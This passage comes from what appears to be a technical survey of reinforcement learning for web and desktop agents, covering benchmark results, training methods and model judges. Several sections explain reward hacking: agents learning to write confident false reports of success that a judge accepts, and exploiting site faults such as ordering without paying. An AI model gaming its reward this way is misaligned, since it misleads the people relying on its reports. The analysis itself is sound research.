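| Gemini 4 Argon | 69.2% | — | Run by Google, August release, offline subset |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Run by Anthropic, August release, changed tasks and grading |

The fairest comparison for Astra is with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own tests. Astra scored 6.9 points higher, and OpenAI says Astra took about 40 minutes per task in a simulation of response times, about 47% less than Sol. OpenAI also lists Claude Opus 5 at 70.2% on the offline subset, 2.4 points behind Astra. Google tested Gemini 4 Argon on the same subset, but with its own harness.

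Fable 5.1's 77.9% can't be compared with Astra's 72.6%, because Anthropic changed the tasks and grading. Astra's score also can't be compared with Opus 4.8's 54.8% from June, or with the students' 72.36% on the original OSWorld, because that was a success rate on much shorter tasks.

Astra's 72.6% is a partial score, not the share of tasks it completed. Sai, an agent from the company Simular, had a partial score of 73.0% and completed 28.25% of the tasks. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, Opus 5 at its second-highest effort setting had a partial score of 73.1% and completed 33.3%. If Astra's attempts followed a similar pattern, it completed roughly a third of its tasks.

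Even results for a single model can vary widely. Snorkel AI lists two binary scores for Opus 5 at maximum effort with batching, 31.43% and 44.33%. It doesn't explain the difference, though a change of release could account for it. The gap of almost 13 points is larger than the one between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in the original tests.

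## Reinforcement learning inside WebArena

Reinforcement learning needs websites that researchers can reset and a program that scores each attempt, and WebArena supplies both. *WebRL* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used it to train the small open model Llama-3.1-8B, raising its success rate from 4.8% to 42.4% on WebArena-Lite, the 165-task selection whose scoring errors Gan and colleagues later audited. *WebAgent-R1* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reported a rise from 8.5% to 44.8% for the same model with a simpler method. Part of both gains came from imitating demonstrations. The rest depended on giving the agent tasks it could sometimes complete, because reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to reinforce.

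### Toy pages with one reward at the end

*World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) introduced an early platform for training agents through keyboard and mouse actions. For tasks on real websites, online workers wrote questions and demonstrated how to find the answers. The platform stored the sites' traffic so that agents could practise offline. Other researchers mostly used MiniWoB, the platform's set of miniature web pages. The public version has 80 tasks, each of which gives the agent a page of 160 by 210 pixels and an instruction, such as to tick certain boxes or deal with an email. In most of them, the only reward is +1 or −1 at the end.

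Agents trained by imitation and RL could complete a range of these tasks. But the paper concluded that agents were still far behind people, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*.

Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration*, showed how quickly this approach fails as tasks get longer. One of their agents learned from ten demonstrations per task and then from its own attempts. It succeeded 98% of the time when it had to tick up to six boxes, and never when it had to tick between five and twelve. It tended to press Submit too early, probably because every demonstration contained that click while the choice of boxes varied. Sometimes it ticked and unticked the same box repeatedly.

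The agent's own attempts helped so little because long tasks are hard to complete by chance. Suppose every page offers 20 things to click and only one sequence of clicks is right. An agent that clicks at random completes a three-click task about once in 8,000 attempts, and a ten-click task about once in ten trillion. Until it succeeds, every attempt gets the same reward, so the rewards don't distinguish good clicks from bad ones.

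Liu and colleagues used demonstrations to limit which actions the agent explores. Their method turns a demonstration of forwarding an email, for example, into a loose pattern: click an email title, click "Forward", type an address, click "Send". The agent explores only actions that fit such patterns, and a stronger model then learns from the successes. This raised the success rate on the large checkbox task from 0% to 84%, but the agent scored 0% on a 12-step task that required acting on every matching post in a social media feed. *Learning to Navigate the Web* instead generated smaller practice instructions for the agent, which then reached 100% on several difficult World of Bits tasks without any demonstrations.

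Neither remedy was enough for real sites. Yao and colleagues pointed out that MiniWoB has no long chains of decisions across several pages, and that its low-level clicks and keystrokes make it hard to extend. Real pages are also much bigger, averaging 1,135 elements in Mind2Web. *A data-driven approach for learning to control computers* (2022) notes that every task in MiniWoB++, Liu and colleagues' extended version, comes with a program that computes the reward. Real websites don't come with such programs, so someone has to write them.

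A language model trained on a great deal of text can roughly predict what a "Forward" button does, so its first attempts at a task are far from random and more likely to succeed. WebArena also came with checks for 812 tasks. *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve At Web Agent Tasks* (2024) fine-tuned a model on data the model had generated itself, which improved its completion rate on WebArena by 31% over the base model.

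### How WebRL turns failures into new tasks

Qi and colleagues began with behaviour cloning. The demonstrations came from scripts that the makers of WebArena-Lite had written to solve each kind of task on each site, and Wei and colleagues count 1,186 valid samples. Imitation took Llama-3.1-8B to 20.6%. RL followed in eight phases, each of which works roughly like this:

1. GPT-4 writes new tasks modelled on ones that the agent has failed.
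2. A critic, a second model that estimates the agent's chance of success, scores each new task. Only tasks with a score between 0.05 and 0.75 go forward.
3. The agent attempts these tasks on WebArena's sites, and an outcome-reward model decides whether each attempt succeeded.
4. Training updates the agent on the new attempts and on stored successes from earlier phases, with a limit on how far it can move from the previous phase's model.

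Some of the new tasks are easier or clearer than the ones the agent failed. One early task is to find order quantities in a store's best-sellers report, and a later version includes the instruction to use a yearly interval for the report. Once the agent can do the clear version, it has a better chance with the vague one. Other tasks add requirements, such as comparing the largest pending orders with the largest completed ones. A sequence of tasks that follows the learner's ability is called a curriculum.

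The tasks GPT-4 generates lack hand-written checks like WebArena's, so the method needs an outcome-reward model. Qi and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model for this purpose on attempts at tasks that do have checks, including variants with different place and product names. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses a similar curriculum, with up to 400 new tasks per phase. Its reward model takes the user's request, the list of actions and the final screen as input, and outputs yes or no to indicate whether the attempt succeeded.

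WebRL's reward model was right about 80% of the time, compared with just over 70% for GPT-4. That still leaves many wrong rewards. If the agent succeeds on a share $s$ of its attempts and the model judges both successes and failures correctly with probability $a$, the share of rewarded attempts that really succeeded is

$$\frac{sa}{sa + (1-s)(1-a)}$$

With $s = 0.2$ and $a = 0.8$, this is 50%, so half of the attempts that training reinforces are failures. At $s = 0.42$ it is 74%. The real errors may not split so evenly between successes and failures, but the calculation shows why a noisy judge does the most damage early in training, when fewer attempts succeed. The judge can still help then, because half of the attempts it accepts are successes, compared with a fifth of all attempts.

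### Limits on forgetting

An agent that trains only on the latest phase can lose what it learned before. WebRL guards against this by penalising divergence from the previous phase's model, $\pi_{\text{prev}}$. If $A(h,a)$ is the advantage of action $a$ after history $h$ (how much better it turns out than the agent's usual result from that point), then the policy that best trades advantage against divergence is

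$$\pi^*(a \mid h) \propto \pi_{\text{prev}}(a \mid h)\, e^{A(h,a)/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, an advantage of 0.5 multiplies an action's weight by about 1.65. With $\beta = 0.01$, the same advantage multiplies the weight by $e^{50}$, so the previous model has little influence. In a one-phase test, a $\beta$ of 0.01 made the results worse, which Qi and colleagues attribute to overfitting on current data.

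WebRL's other safeguard is to replay only the stored successes that the current model finds moderately familiar, as measured by perplexity. The chosen range corresponds to an average probability between 50% and 95% for the recorded actions. After one phase, training on this range gave a success rate of 31.5%, compared with 29.1% without a filter and 23.0% with only the unfamiliar examples. The difference between 31.5% and 29.1% is only four of the 165 tasks, so the filter's benefit over replaying everything is uncertain.

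### What WebRL gained

| Model | Prompted only | After imitation | After WebRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.8% | 20.6% | 42.4% |
| GLM-4-9B | 6.1% | 22.4% | 43.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 12.7% | 23.0% | 49.1% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, imitation added about 16 points and WebRL's later phases added about 22. More imitation would probably have added less than those phases did, since the model reached only 23.0% when Qi and colleagues trained it to copy its own successful attempts, a method called filtered behaviour cloning. DigiRL, an RL method that trains on a fixed set of tasks, reached 30.3%.

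The models trained only by imitation often got stuck repeating an action, such as scrolling down a table. The WebRL agent did this less and recovered better from failed steps. It learned, for example, to search for "Pharmacy near CMU" when a map search for "Pharmacy near CMU within a 20-minute walking distance" found nothing. This is sensible, but it also reflects how the search box works on one of WebArena's sites.

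Qi and colleagues tested four versions of the method with parts removed, which finished between 20.0% and 34.5%. Without stored successes, performance got worse over time, and without both the stored successes and the divergence limit, the agent ended below the 20.6% it had reached through imitation. An agent trained only on the first phase's tasks kept improving, but more slowly and to a lower ceiling than with the full method. Forgetting was therefore at least as serious a problem as the shortage of suitable tasks.

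### Comparing attempts within a group

After behaviour cloning, WebAgent-R1 trains the agent by reinforcement learning on the 647 WebArena tasks outside the 165-task test set. WebArena's own checks give each attempt a reward of 1 or 0. The method uses no critic, outcome-reward model, stored successful attempts or generated tasks.

The training method is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers had used mainly for single-answer problems such as mathematics. Wei and colleagues extended it to whole trajectories. The agent makes $G$ attempts at the same task, with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and the advantage of attempt $i$ is

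$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75}$, or about 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433$, about +1.73, and each failure gets $-0.25/0.433$, about −0.58. If only one attempt succeeds, its advantage rises to +2.65, so rare successes count for more. If none or all of the attempts succeed, every reward equals the mean, so all the advantages are zero and the agent learns nothing from the task.

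Training then raises the following quantity:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i}\frac{1}{|a_{ij}|}\sum_{k=1}^{|a_{ij}|}\Big[\min\big(\rho_{ijk}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{ijk}, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}\Big]$$

Attempt $i$ has $n_i$ actions, and action $a_{ij}$ has $|a_{ij}|$ tokens. The ratio $\rho_{ijk}$ is the current probability of a token divided by its probability when the agent made the attempt. Clipping removes the incentive to move this ratio too far in one update. Wei and colleagues used $\epsilon = 0.2$, so if a token in a successful attempt started at a probability of 0.30, raising it above 0.36 does not increase the objective further. The last term is a small penalty for divergence, with $\beta = 0.001$.

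Every token in an attempt gets the same $A_i$, whether or not it helped. *Web-Shepherd* (2025) instead trains a reward model that scores each step. But a weak step-level judge can lower an agent's success rate. When GPT-4o-mini chose among GPT-4o's proposed actions, GPT-4o's success rate on WebArena-Lite fell from 31.5% to 26.7%.

Long attempts also use a lot of memory, because the code of one page can run to thousands of tokens. WebAgent-R1 therefore replaces the previous page with a short placeholder when a new one arrives, but keeps the full list of actions. The agent can't look back at a price it saw three pages ago unless it wrote the price down, and it is prompted to record useful information in notes.

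The attempts in a group run in parallel, each in its own browser with its own cookies. But according to *WEBSERV*, several agents can act on the same web server, which can make training unstable. One attempt might delete a post that another needs to edit. The second would then fail even if its actions were correct, and the update would make those actions less likely.

### Why the agent needs some successes first

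If each of eight attempts succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that the group contains both successes and failures is $1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$.

| Chance of success per attempt | Chance of a group with something to learn from |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 7.7% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 75% | 90% |
| 99% | 7.7% |

A curriculum keeps tasks near the middle of this table. WebRL compares attempts with a critic's estimate instead of with each other, but for much the same reason it keeps only tasks that score between 0.05 and 0.75. A warm start raises the agent's chance of success before RL begins, which moves it towards the middle.

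Wei and colleagues applied RL directly to Qwen-2.5-3B, a small open model, without first training it on demonstrations (behaviour cloning). Its success rate started at 6.1% and fell slightly. The model often wrote incomplete actions, such as commands missing a required part, so it rarely earned a reward. After behaviour cloning, the same model started RL at 20.0% and reached 33.9%. A stronger model might not need demonstrations, since it might write valid actions from the start.

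The demonstrations may also be too prescriptive. In another test, Wei and colleagues added long written reasoning from a stronger model to the demonstrations. This increased the success rate after imitation to 24.5%, but RL then raised it only to 30.3%. They suspect that copying the reasoning made the agent less likely to try other approaches. After RL, the agents trained with and without this reasoning differed by only six tasks, so this is weak evidence at most. Yang and colleagues, who trained on live sites, had a similar concern and warmed up their model on just 412 successful trajectories.

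### What the 44.8% includes

The headline rise from 8.5% to 44.8% overstates how much WebAgent-R1's own RL improved Llama-3.1-8B. According to an appendix, this run started from WebRL's released checkpoint to make the comparison fair. If that was the fully trained model, as the explanation suggests, it had already reached 42.4%, and WebAgent-R1's RL added 2.4 points, or four tasks out of 165.

The starting figures differ between the two papers because the prompts differed. Llama-3.1-8B completed 4.8% of the tasks with a plain prompt and 8.5% when instructed to think before each action. The same change in prompt raised OpenAI's o4-mini from 15.9% to 36.9%.

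The evidence for RL is clearer with the smaller model, Qwen-2.5-3B, which went from 33 completed tasks to 56 after training. That gain is too large to attribute to chance in the choice of test tasks. But it was uneven across sites, with completed tasks rising from 5 to 16 on GitLab and falling from 8 to 5 on the forum.

A success rate near 45% on 165 tasks has a margin of error of about eight points, not counting variation between training runs. *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* reports that RL results often depend on random seeds and on the settings used to sample the model's output, and for this reason it tests 240 configurations of imitation followed by GRPO on Llama-3.1-8B. WebAgent-R1's 44.8% is therefore good evidence that a much simpler method can perform about as well as WebRL from the same starting point, but only weak evidence that it performs better.

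### Familiar sites and faulty rewards

Both teams trained and tested on the same five websites, so an agent can do well by learning where to find GitLab's settings or which searches work on the map. WebArena's 812 tasks also come from only 241 templates. Unless the test set holds out whole templates, some test tasks differ from a training task only in a name or a date.

Knowledge of these sites seems to help an agent a lot, however the agent acquires it. *WebATLAS* (Cheng, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) reached 63% on WebArena-Lite without training a model on the sites. Its agent explores each site beforehand, stores what every action led to, and uses this map to predict the results of its next moves. Planning and look-ahead also contributed, so the 63% can't be credited to exploration alone. By contrast, GPT-5.5 scored at most 30.91% in Gan and colleagues' simple harness. That is lower than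 the score of an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024, though the smaller model is probably not the better web agent.

The rewards also have faults. People verified the 165 test tasks in WebArena-Lite, and *Web-Shepherd* describes the scoring code for those tasks as corrected. WebAgent-R1 trains on the remaining 647 WebArena tasks, some of which presumably contain the kinds of errors that Miyai and colleagues found in about a fifth of the tasks they examined.

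A wrong reference answer that no agent would give does little harm, because every attempt scores 0 and the group has no effect on training. A check that passes some attempts and fails others for the wrong reason does more harm. Suppose three of eight attempts find the right answer, but one gives it in a full sentence and the check requires an exact match. The evaluator passes only the other two, and the full-sentence attempt gets an advantage of −0.58 on every step, including its correct clicks. Over many tasks, the agent learns to give short answers. This raises its score on a test with the same kind of checks, though it may be no better at finding information. Where a check only looks for a phrase somewhere in the answer, RL could instead teach the agent to copy more of the page.

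### Generated websites

One way to reduce dependence on five sites is to build many more. *WebAnything* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses AI models to rebuild real websites automatically. One model explores a site in a browser, records what each action does and writes a local copy. A separate verifier tests the copy and sends back any faults. By October 2026 the project had 244 sites and 12,984 tasks that agents had run and the evaluators had accepted. Model calls cost an average of at least $2.63 per site for the 84 sites with cost records.

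The training gains that Xie, Cai and colleagues report come from supervised fine-tuning, which is imitation, on 5,856 recorded trajectories. They did no RL. The model was Qwen3.5-9B, and the tests used other projects' websites:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| REAL, simulated copies of real sites | 22 of 91 tasks | 31 of 91 tasks |
| WebArena-Verified, all tasks | 16.41% | 29.74% |
| Tasks that change something on a site | 10.51% | 42.01% |
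| Tasks that ask for a page | 22.22% | 40.71% |
| Tasks that ask for information | 20.75% | 12.00% |

This is better evidence of transfer than the WebArena-Lite results, because the model trained on the project's own reconstructions rather than on WebArena's copies. On the tasks in the last row, the trained model's score rose from 12.00% to 32.31% when the team ignored errors in the required answer format. They don't give the untrained model's score under this lenient rule, so it is unclear whether training made the model better or worse at finding information.

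RL on more varied tasks is also possible with very simple updates. *WebGym* (2026) offers a large collection of tasks on live sites, and an 8-billion-parameter model trained there improved from 26.2% to 42.9% on the collection's test tasks. *WebGym* calls the method RL but notes that the update is equivalent to filtered behaviour cloning. With rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline, failed attempts contribute nothing to the policy gradient, so training only makes successful attempts more likely. The same kind of update barely helped in WebRL's comparison. The models and tasks differ too much to say why, though WebGym's larger supply of tasks may have helped.

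In *WebEvolver*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues train a second language model to predict the page that follows an action. For part of the training, this model replaces the website, acting as a virtual web server that generates practice data. They designed it because agents that train on their own attempts often stop improving when they explore too little.

A site generated for RL has to work correctly as well as look right. WebAnything's copies of five sites looked closer to the originals than versions people had built with coding agents, but they passed only 19 of 30 functional tests, compared with 23 for the human-assisted versions. The checks run by the model that builds a site are also unreliable. In 229 paired reports, these checks passed 219 times, but a separate verifier found well-supported discrepancies in 39 of the pairs. A broken button that makes a task impossible only causes all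 eight attempts in a group to score zero, but a fault that lets an agent finish an order without paying is worse, because RL would teach the agent to exploit it.

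## Reinforcement learning from screenshots on desktops and live websites

WebRL and WebAgent-R1 trained agents on text versions of a few websites that researchers could reset, and WebAgent-R1 took its rewards from WebArena's scripts. Researchers can't reset live websites, and neither live websites nor most desktop programs come with scripts that check the result. Developers who train agents in these settings usually give them screenshots and use another model to judge the result. The agent learns to do whatever the judge accepts, so the judge's quality matters as much as the training method.

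### What OpenAI disclosed about its Computer-Using Agent

OpenAI released its browser agent Operator in January 2025. The Decoder reported that its model, the Computer-Using Agent (CUA), works from raw screen content and controls a virtual mouse and keyboard. According to OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), the model combines GPT-4o's ability to interpret images with reasoning developed through RL. It needs no special programming interface to a website or operating system.

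Operator scored 38.1% on OSWorld, 58.1% on WebArena and 87% on WebVoyager at launch, according to *Test Scores of ChatGPT’s All-new Computer-Using Agent “Operator” Might Blow Your Minds* (Harshit, 2025). The OSWorld score was about three times the best result from the benchmark's first tests, nine months earlier. Other researchers later measured lower success rates for Operator on live websites.

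The launch scores don't show how much RL contributed, because OpenAI did not publish the model's scores before RL. It also did not publish the training tasks, the source of the rewards or the number of attempts. OpenWebRL (Yang et al.) lists closed training data and pipelines among the main barriers to open research on web agents.

### UI-TARS-2 and its four components

ByteDance's *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) gives a fuller account of large-scale training. Its method has four main components:

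- Sandboxes give the agent contained computers to practise on.
- A "data flywheel" feeds the output of each version of the model into the training data for the next.
- Multi-turn RL rewards whole attempts with many actions, as in WebAgent-R1.
- Parameter interpolation merges agents that specialise in different fields, by averaging their weights.

For agents with weights $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_K$, a merged model has weights $\theta = \sum_k \alpha_k \theta_k$, where the shares $\alpha_k$ add up to 1. The team can therefore train a browsing agent and a programming agent separately, then combine them into one model.

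A desktop takes time to respond to each click, so a single machine would produce too few attempts to train on. Large projects run many virtual machines in parallel, sometimes thousands.

Yang and colleagues classify the RL method as a multi-turn version of PPO, the algorithm that WebGPT used. PPO normally trains a critic to estimate the chance of success, so different steps of one attempt can receive different amounts of credit. If opening the right settings page raises the estimate from 0.2 to 0.6, that click gets a credit of about 0.4, while a useless scroll gets roughly zero. Group-relative optimisation, which WebAgent-R1 used, gives every step of an attempt the same credit. The critic is useful only if its estimates are good, and good estimates are hard to learn when most attempts fail.

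UI-TARS-2 scored 29.6% on BrowseComp, 45.3% on Terminal Bench, which tests command-line work, and 68.7% on SWE-Bench Verified, which tests bug fixing in real code. The report concludes that its training methods carry over to other interactive fields. The merged model includes agents trained for other fields, so these scores don't show that training on graphical interfaces makes a model better at programming. ByteDance has not released the weights, data or code, according to Yang and colleagues, so other researchers can't remove one component at a time to see which ones matter.

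### A small model trained on live websites

OpenWebRL, from June 2026, is the most detailed public case on live sites. Yang and colleagues started from Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model that accepts images, and trained it in four steps:

1. They filtered the 292,000 tasks in WebGym, an earlier collection. They removed tasks that overlapped with the tests, tasks on unstable sites and near-duplicates, which left about 2,200 tasks for RL.
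2. A much larger open model, Qwen3-VL-235B, made four attempts at each of 15,601 tasks, and GPT-4.1 judged the results. The team kept 412 successful attempts from 70 websites, choosing the shortest success for each task.
3. The small model learned to imitate these attempts.
4. It then practised on the RL tasks in live browsers, and GPT-4.1 judged each completed attempt.

An attempt earned a positive reward only if its actions were in the right format and GPT-4.1 judged it successful. It earned a negative reward if it ended because of repeated format errors, and zero in all other cases.

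The update is a variant of the one in WebAgent-R1, which divides each attempt's contribution by its number of steps, so a step in a 30-step attempt counts a fifth as much as a step in a 6-step attempt. Yang and colleagues dropped this division because it weakens the learning signal from harder tasks. They also replaced every group in which all attempts had the same reward with another group, which kept the amount of useful data in each update constant. Training was less stable without this replacement.

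Training used about 54,000 attempts. The limit was 15 steps per attempt for the first 90 rounds and 30 steps for another 50.

| Model | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop (shopping tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, untrained | 52.6% | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| After imitation | 60.2% | 47.0% | 48.7% |
| After RL | 74.1% | 67.0% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, the teacher | 66.4% | 63.7% | 56.7% |

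On Online-Mind2Web, imitation added 15 points and RL another 20. The trained model scored higher than its teacher on all three benchmarks, although its lead on Online-Mind2Web was only ten of 300 tasks. Yang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter version in the same way, and it also scored 67.0% on Online-Mind2Web.

RL raised success on the hard Online-Mind2Web tasks by 22.3 points when it started from the imitation-trained model, but by only 2.3 points when it started from the model without imitation training. A model that first copied 1,900 attempts improved quickly during RL, then levelled off below the one that had copied 412. The team suspects that heavy imitation leaves a model less able to change, but the larger set was also less carefully selected, so the number of examples may not be the cause.

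### Written notes instead of old screenshots

Thirty screenshots can exceed the model's input limit, so OpenWebRL's harness keeps only the latest one. The agent's memory of earlier pages consists of the reasoning it wrote at each step and short messages from the harness, which compare the page before and after each action. For example, if a scroll has no effect because the page is already at the bottom, the message includes that information, which might not be clear from a screenshot alone.

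Yang and colleagues removed these elements one at a time, in training runs with a limit of 15 steps:

| Version | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 70.1% | 65.0% | 63.3% |
| Two latest screenshots instead of one | 68.2% | 65.3% | 59.3% |
| No messages from the harness | 64.9% | 57.0% | 56.7% |
| No earlier reasoning | 55.5% | 41.3% | 54.7% |

Keeping the agent's earlier reasoning mattered most. Without it, the agent must work out its plan again on every page and loses any price or date no longer on the screen. Adding a second screenshot did not consistently help, and it raised training compute from about 240 to 400 GPU-hours.

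The evidence for lengthening attempts partway through training is more mixed. On Online-Mind2Web, the two-stage schedule scored 67.0%, compared with 65.4% for a limit of 30 steps throughout, a difference of about five tasks. On WebVoyager, the gap was 7.4 points across 595 tasks, which is harder to attribute to chance.

RL also shortened the agent's average attempt from 14.0 steps to 8.9 during the first stage of training. The agent wrote longer notes at difficult points, such as when something blocked its progress, while its routine steps stayed about as short as before.

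### WebGym's many tasks and simple update

*WebGym* (January 2026) focuses more on the supply of tasks and less on the training method. It combines ten existing task sets and has GPT-4o write a rubric for each task, which lists the facts that a correct attempt must establish. GPT-4o then makes easier tasks by dropping parts of the rubric, so the easier tasks are possible if the original is. For example, one task asks for an upcoming piano concert by a winner of the Chopin Competition, along with details of the pianist and the venue. Its easier versions ask only about the pianist or only about the concert.

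The result is 292,092 tasks on 127,645 websites, although the 20 most common sites account for about half of the tasks. The test set has 1,167 tasks, each from a different website that does not appear in training, so it is a stricter test of transfer than WebArena-Lite.

The training method is REINFORCE, a simple form of RL, which here learns only from successful attempts. It raised the score of the base model, Qwen3-VL-8B, from 26.2% to 42.9%, as reported above. GPT-5 scored 29.8% on a sample of 300 test tasks, but it used a prompt written for Qwen's models, so its score probably understates its ability.

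Two additions improved the simple method. The agent updates a written memory at every step, much as OpenWebRL's agent relies on its earlier reasoning. Training also skips any action that left the screen unchanged, even in a successful attempt, because it would otherwise reinforce useless repeated clicks along with the useful ones.

WebGym's gain of 16.7 points and the 20-point gain from OpenWebRL's RL stage come from different models and tests, so they don't show which method is better. OpenWebRL learns from failures as well as successes. *WebGym* says this should help, but its team left failures out because training was more stable without them.

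### How a judge's mistakes enter training

A live shop has no script that confirms whether the agent found the cheapest suitable blind. WebGym, OpenWebRL and many similar projects therefore reward whatever a model judge accepts. The calculation above for WebRL's reward model assumed that a judge is equally reliable on successes and failures. More generally, if an agent succeeds on a share $s$ of its attempts, and the judge accepts a share $t$ of the successes and a share $f$ of the failures, the share of rewarded attempts that really failed is

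$$\frac{(1-s)f}{st + (1-s)f}$$

Suppose an agent succeeds on 20% of its attempts, and a judge accepts 90% of successes and 10% of failures. Out of 100 attempts, the judge accepts 18 of the 20 successes and 8 of the 80 failures. Training therefore rewards 26 attempts, of which 8, or 31%, were failures.

A stricter judge can be useful even if it rejects more successful attempts. If it accepted 70% of successes and 5% of failures, the share of rewards going to failures would drop from 31% to 22% for the agent that succeeds 20% of the time, though that agent would receive fewer rewards overall. In a comparison with human verdicts on 80 attempts, WebGym's rubrics led GPT-4o to accept fewer wrong attempts and reject more correct ones.

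This calculation treats the judge's errors as random, but RL can find systematic errors. In the example, an ordinary attempt earns an average reward of $0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.26$. Suppose the agent learns to stop early and write a confident report of success, which the judge accepts 40% of the time. This earns 0.40 on average, so training favours the false report over an honest attempt. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the task better.

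Yang and colleagues saw it when they used an untrained 8-billion-parameter model as the judge. Training rewards rose above those in their other runs, but success on the test tasks was much lower. They then trained a judge of the same size on GPT-4.1's verdicts for 12,500 attempts. It agreed with GPT-4.1 on 89.8% of new attempts, and the agent trained with it scored 67.3% on Online-Mind2Web, about the same as with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Using the small judge also saved about $545 in fees for the 43,200 verdicts in a typical run. However, the 89.8% figure measures agreement with GPT-4.1 rather than accuracy, and the small judge has probably learned some of GPT-4.1's mistakes.

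### Searching for the decisive screenshot

Judges make some mistakes because they read too many screenshots at once. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a judge on 123 attempts in which a single screenshot settled the outcome. The judge always received that screenshot. As it received more from the same attempt, its F1 score, which combines the share of successes it finds with the share of its acceptances that are right, fell from 68 to 61. Blank or noisy images that took up the same space did not lower the score.

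Their own judge, SeekJudge, uses one 9-billion-parameter model in four roles:

1. For each action, it compares the screenshots before and after and writes down what changed.
2. It identifies which button or field each click hit.
3. It reads the resulting text timeline. If the timeline doesn't settle the matter, it chooses one screenshot and writes a specific question about it.
4. It answers the question from that screenshot alone. The third and fourth roles can alternate for up to eight rounds before the final score.

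The reward adds the average grade of the individual steps to a continuous final score, so it can also distinguish better failed attempts from worse ones.

Wan and colleagues trained agents on OSWorld tasks in a browser, a presentation program and the operating system, using either SeekJudge or OSWorld's own checks as the reward. Averaged over two base models, agents trained with SeekJudge succeeded on 29.8% of new tasks, and those trained with OSWorld's checks succeeded on 26.5%. Both groups were scored with OSWorld's checks, which if anything favoured the agents trained on them. Those agents did better on the training tasks but worse on new ones, perhaps because they had learned to satisfy particular checks.

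The 3.3-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance, since its standard error is about 1.15, but each type of software had only 12 to 24 training and test tasks. SeekJudge's scoring also still depended on scripts, because the team tuned it on about 1,000 attempts that OSWorld's checks had labelled. Without this tuning, SeekJudge still led by 36.5% to 30.4% in a test on the presentation program.

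The team also measured reward hacking by scoring every training attempt with both the judge and OSWorld's checks. With an older judge called CUAJudge, the judge's pass rate rose by 30.1 points during training, while the pass rate under OSWorld's checks rose by only 5.1. With SeekJudge, the judge's pass rate rose by 13.7 points and the rate under OSWorld's checks by 9.5. Some of the remaining gap may be correct work that OSWorld's checks wrongly reject. A person who reviewed 71 disagreements between another judge and a benchmark's scripts sided with the judge in 48.

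### Correcting for known error rates

Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, keep a simple judge and adjust the reward instead. Their judge, a 7-billion-parameter model, sees only the task and the final screenshot. They first measure its error rates on tasks with known outcomes. During training, they replace its verdict $\tilde r$, which is 1 or 0, with

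$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - f}{t - f}$$

With the judge from the example, an accepted attempt gets a reward of $0.9/0.8 = 1.125$ and a rejected one gets $-0.1/0.8 = -0.125$. The judge's errors then cancel out on average, since a real success earns an average of $0.9 \times 1.125 - 0.1 \times 0.125 = 1$ and a real failure earns an average of 0.

The paper tests this with PPO on macOS, Windows and Linux, training a separate agent for each system. Agents trained with corrected rewards scored on average 12.6 points higher than the untrained agent and 5.1 points higher than agents trained with the raw verdicts. On OSWorld, the Linux benchmark, the untrained agent scored 28.3%, raw verdicts gave 41.8% and corrected rewards gave 43.2%. According to the paper's conclusion, raw verdicts slightly reduced performance on OSWorld, but these figures show a 13.5-point gain over the untrained agent.

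It is also unclear why the correction should help when each system has its own agent, because it then subtracts the same constant from every reward and divides the result by another. PPO's baseline should absorb most of the subtraction, and the division only makes the updates larger. A group-relative method would cancel both exactly. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that such changes make no difference to policy-gradient methods in expectation, and they give no margins of error. Their stronger finding is that a judge can provide a useful reward from a single screenshot.

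The correction can't prevent reward hacking either, because it assumes the judge's error rates stay the same while the agent changes. An agent that learns to produce convincing final screens raises $f$.

### Grading actions before they happen

A verdict on a whole attempt doesn't tell the agent which of its 20 clicks was wrong. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PRO-CUA*, reward single actions:

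1. The current agent attempts 256 tasks on live sites, and the harness stores the pages it reaches.
2. For each stored page, the agent proposes several possible next actions. The harness does not execute them.
3. A process reward model, which is a judge for single steps, sees the page with the proposed click marked on it. It accepts the action if it is well aimed and useful for the task.
4. Training makes the accepted actions more likely and the rejected ones less likely. The cycle then repeats, ten times in all.

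This lets an agent learn from an attempt that ended in a wrong answer, since some steps may have been good and others show where to improve. He and colleagues compared the method with two others in which the agent also learns from its own attempts. One copies successful attempts, and the other rewards an action only if it matches the one that led to success.

| Qwen3-VL-4B | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web |
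|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.5% | 16.7% |
| Copying successful attempts | 29.7% | 23.7% |
| Rewarding matching actions | 34.7% | 29.9% |
| PRO-CUA | 42.4% | 28.8% |

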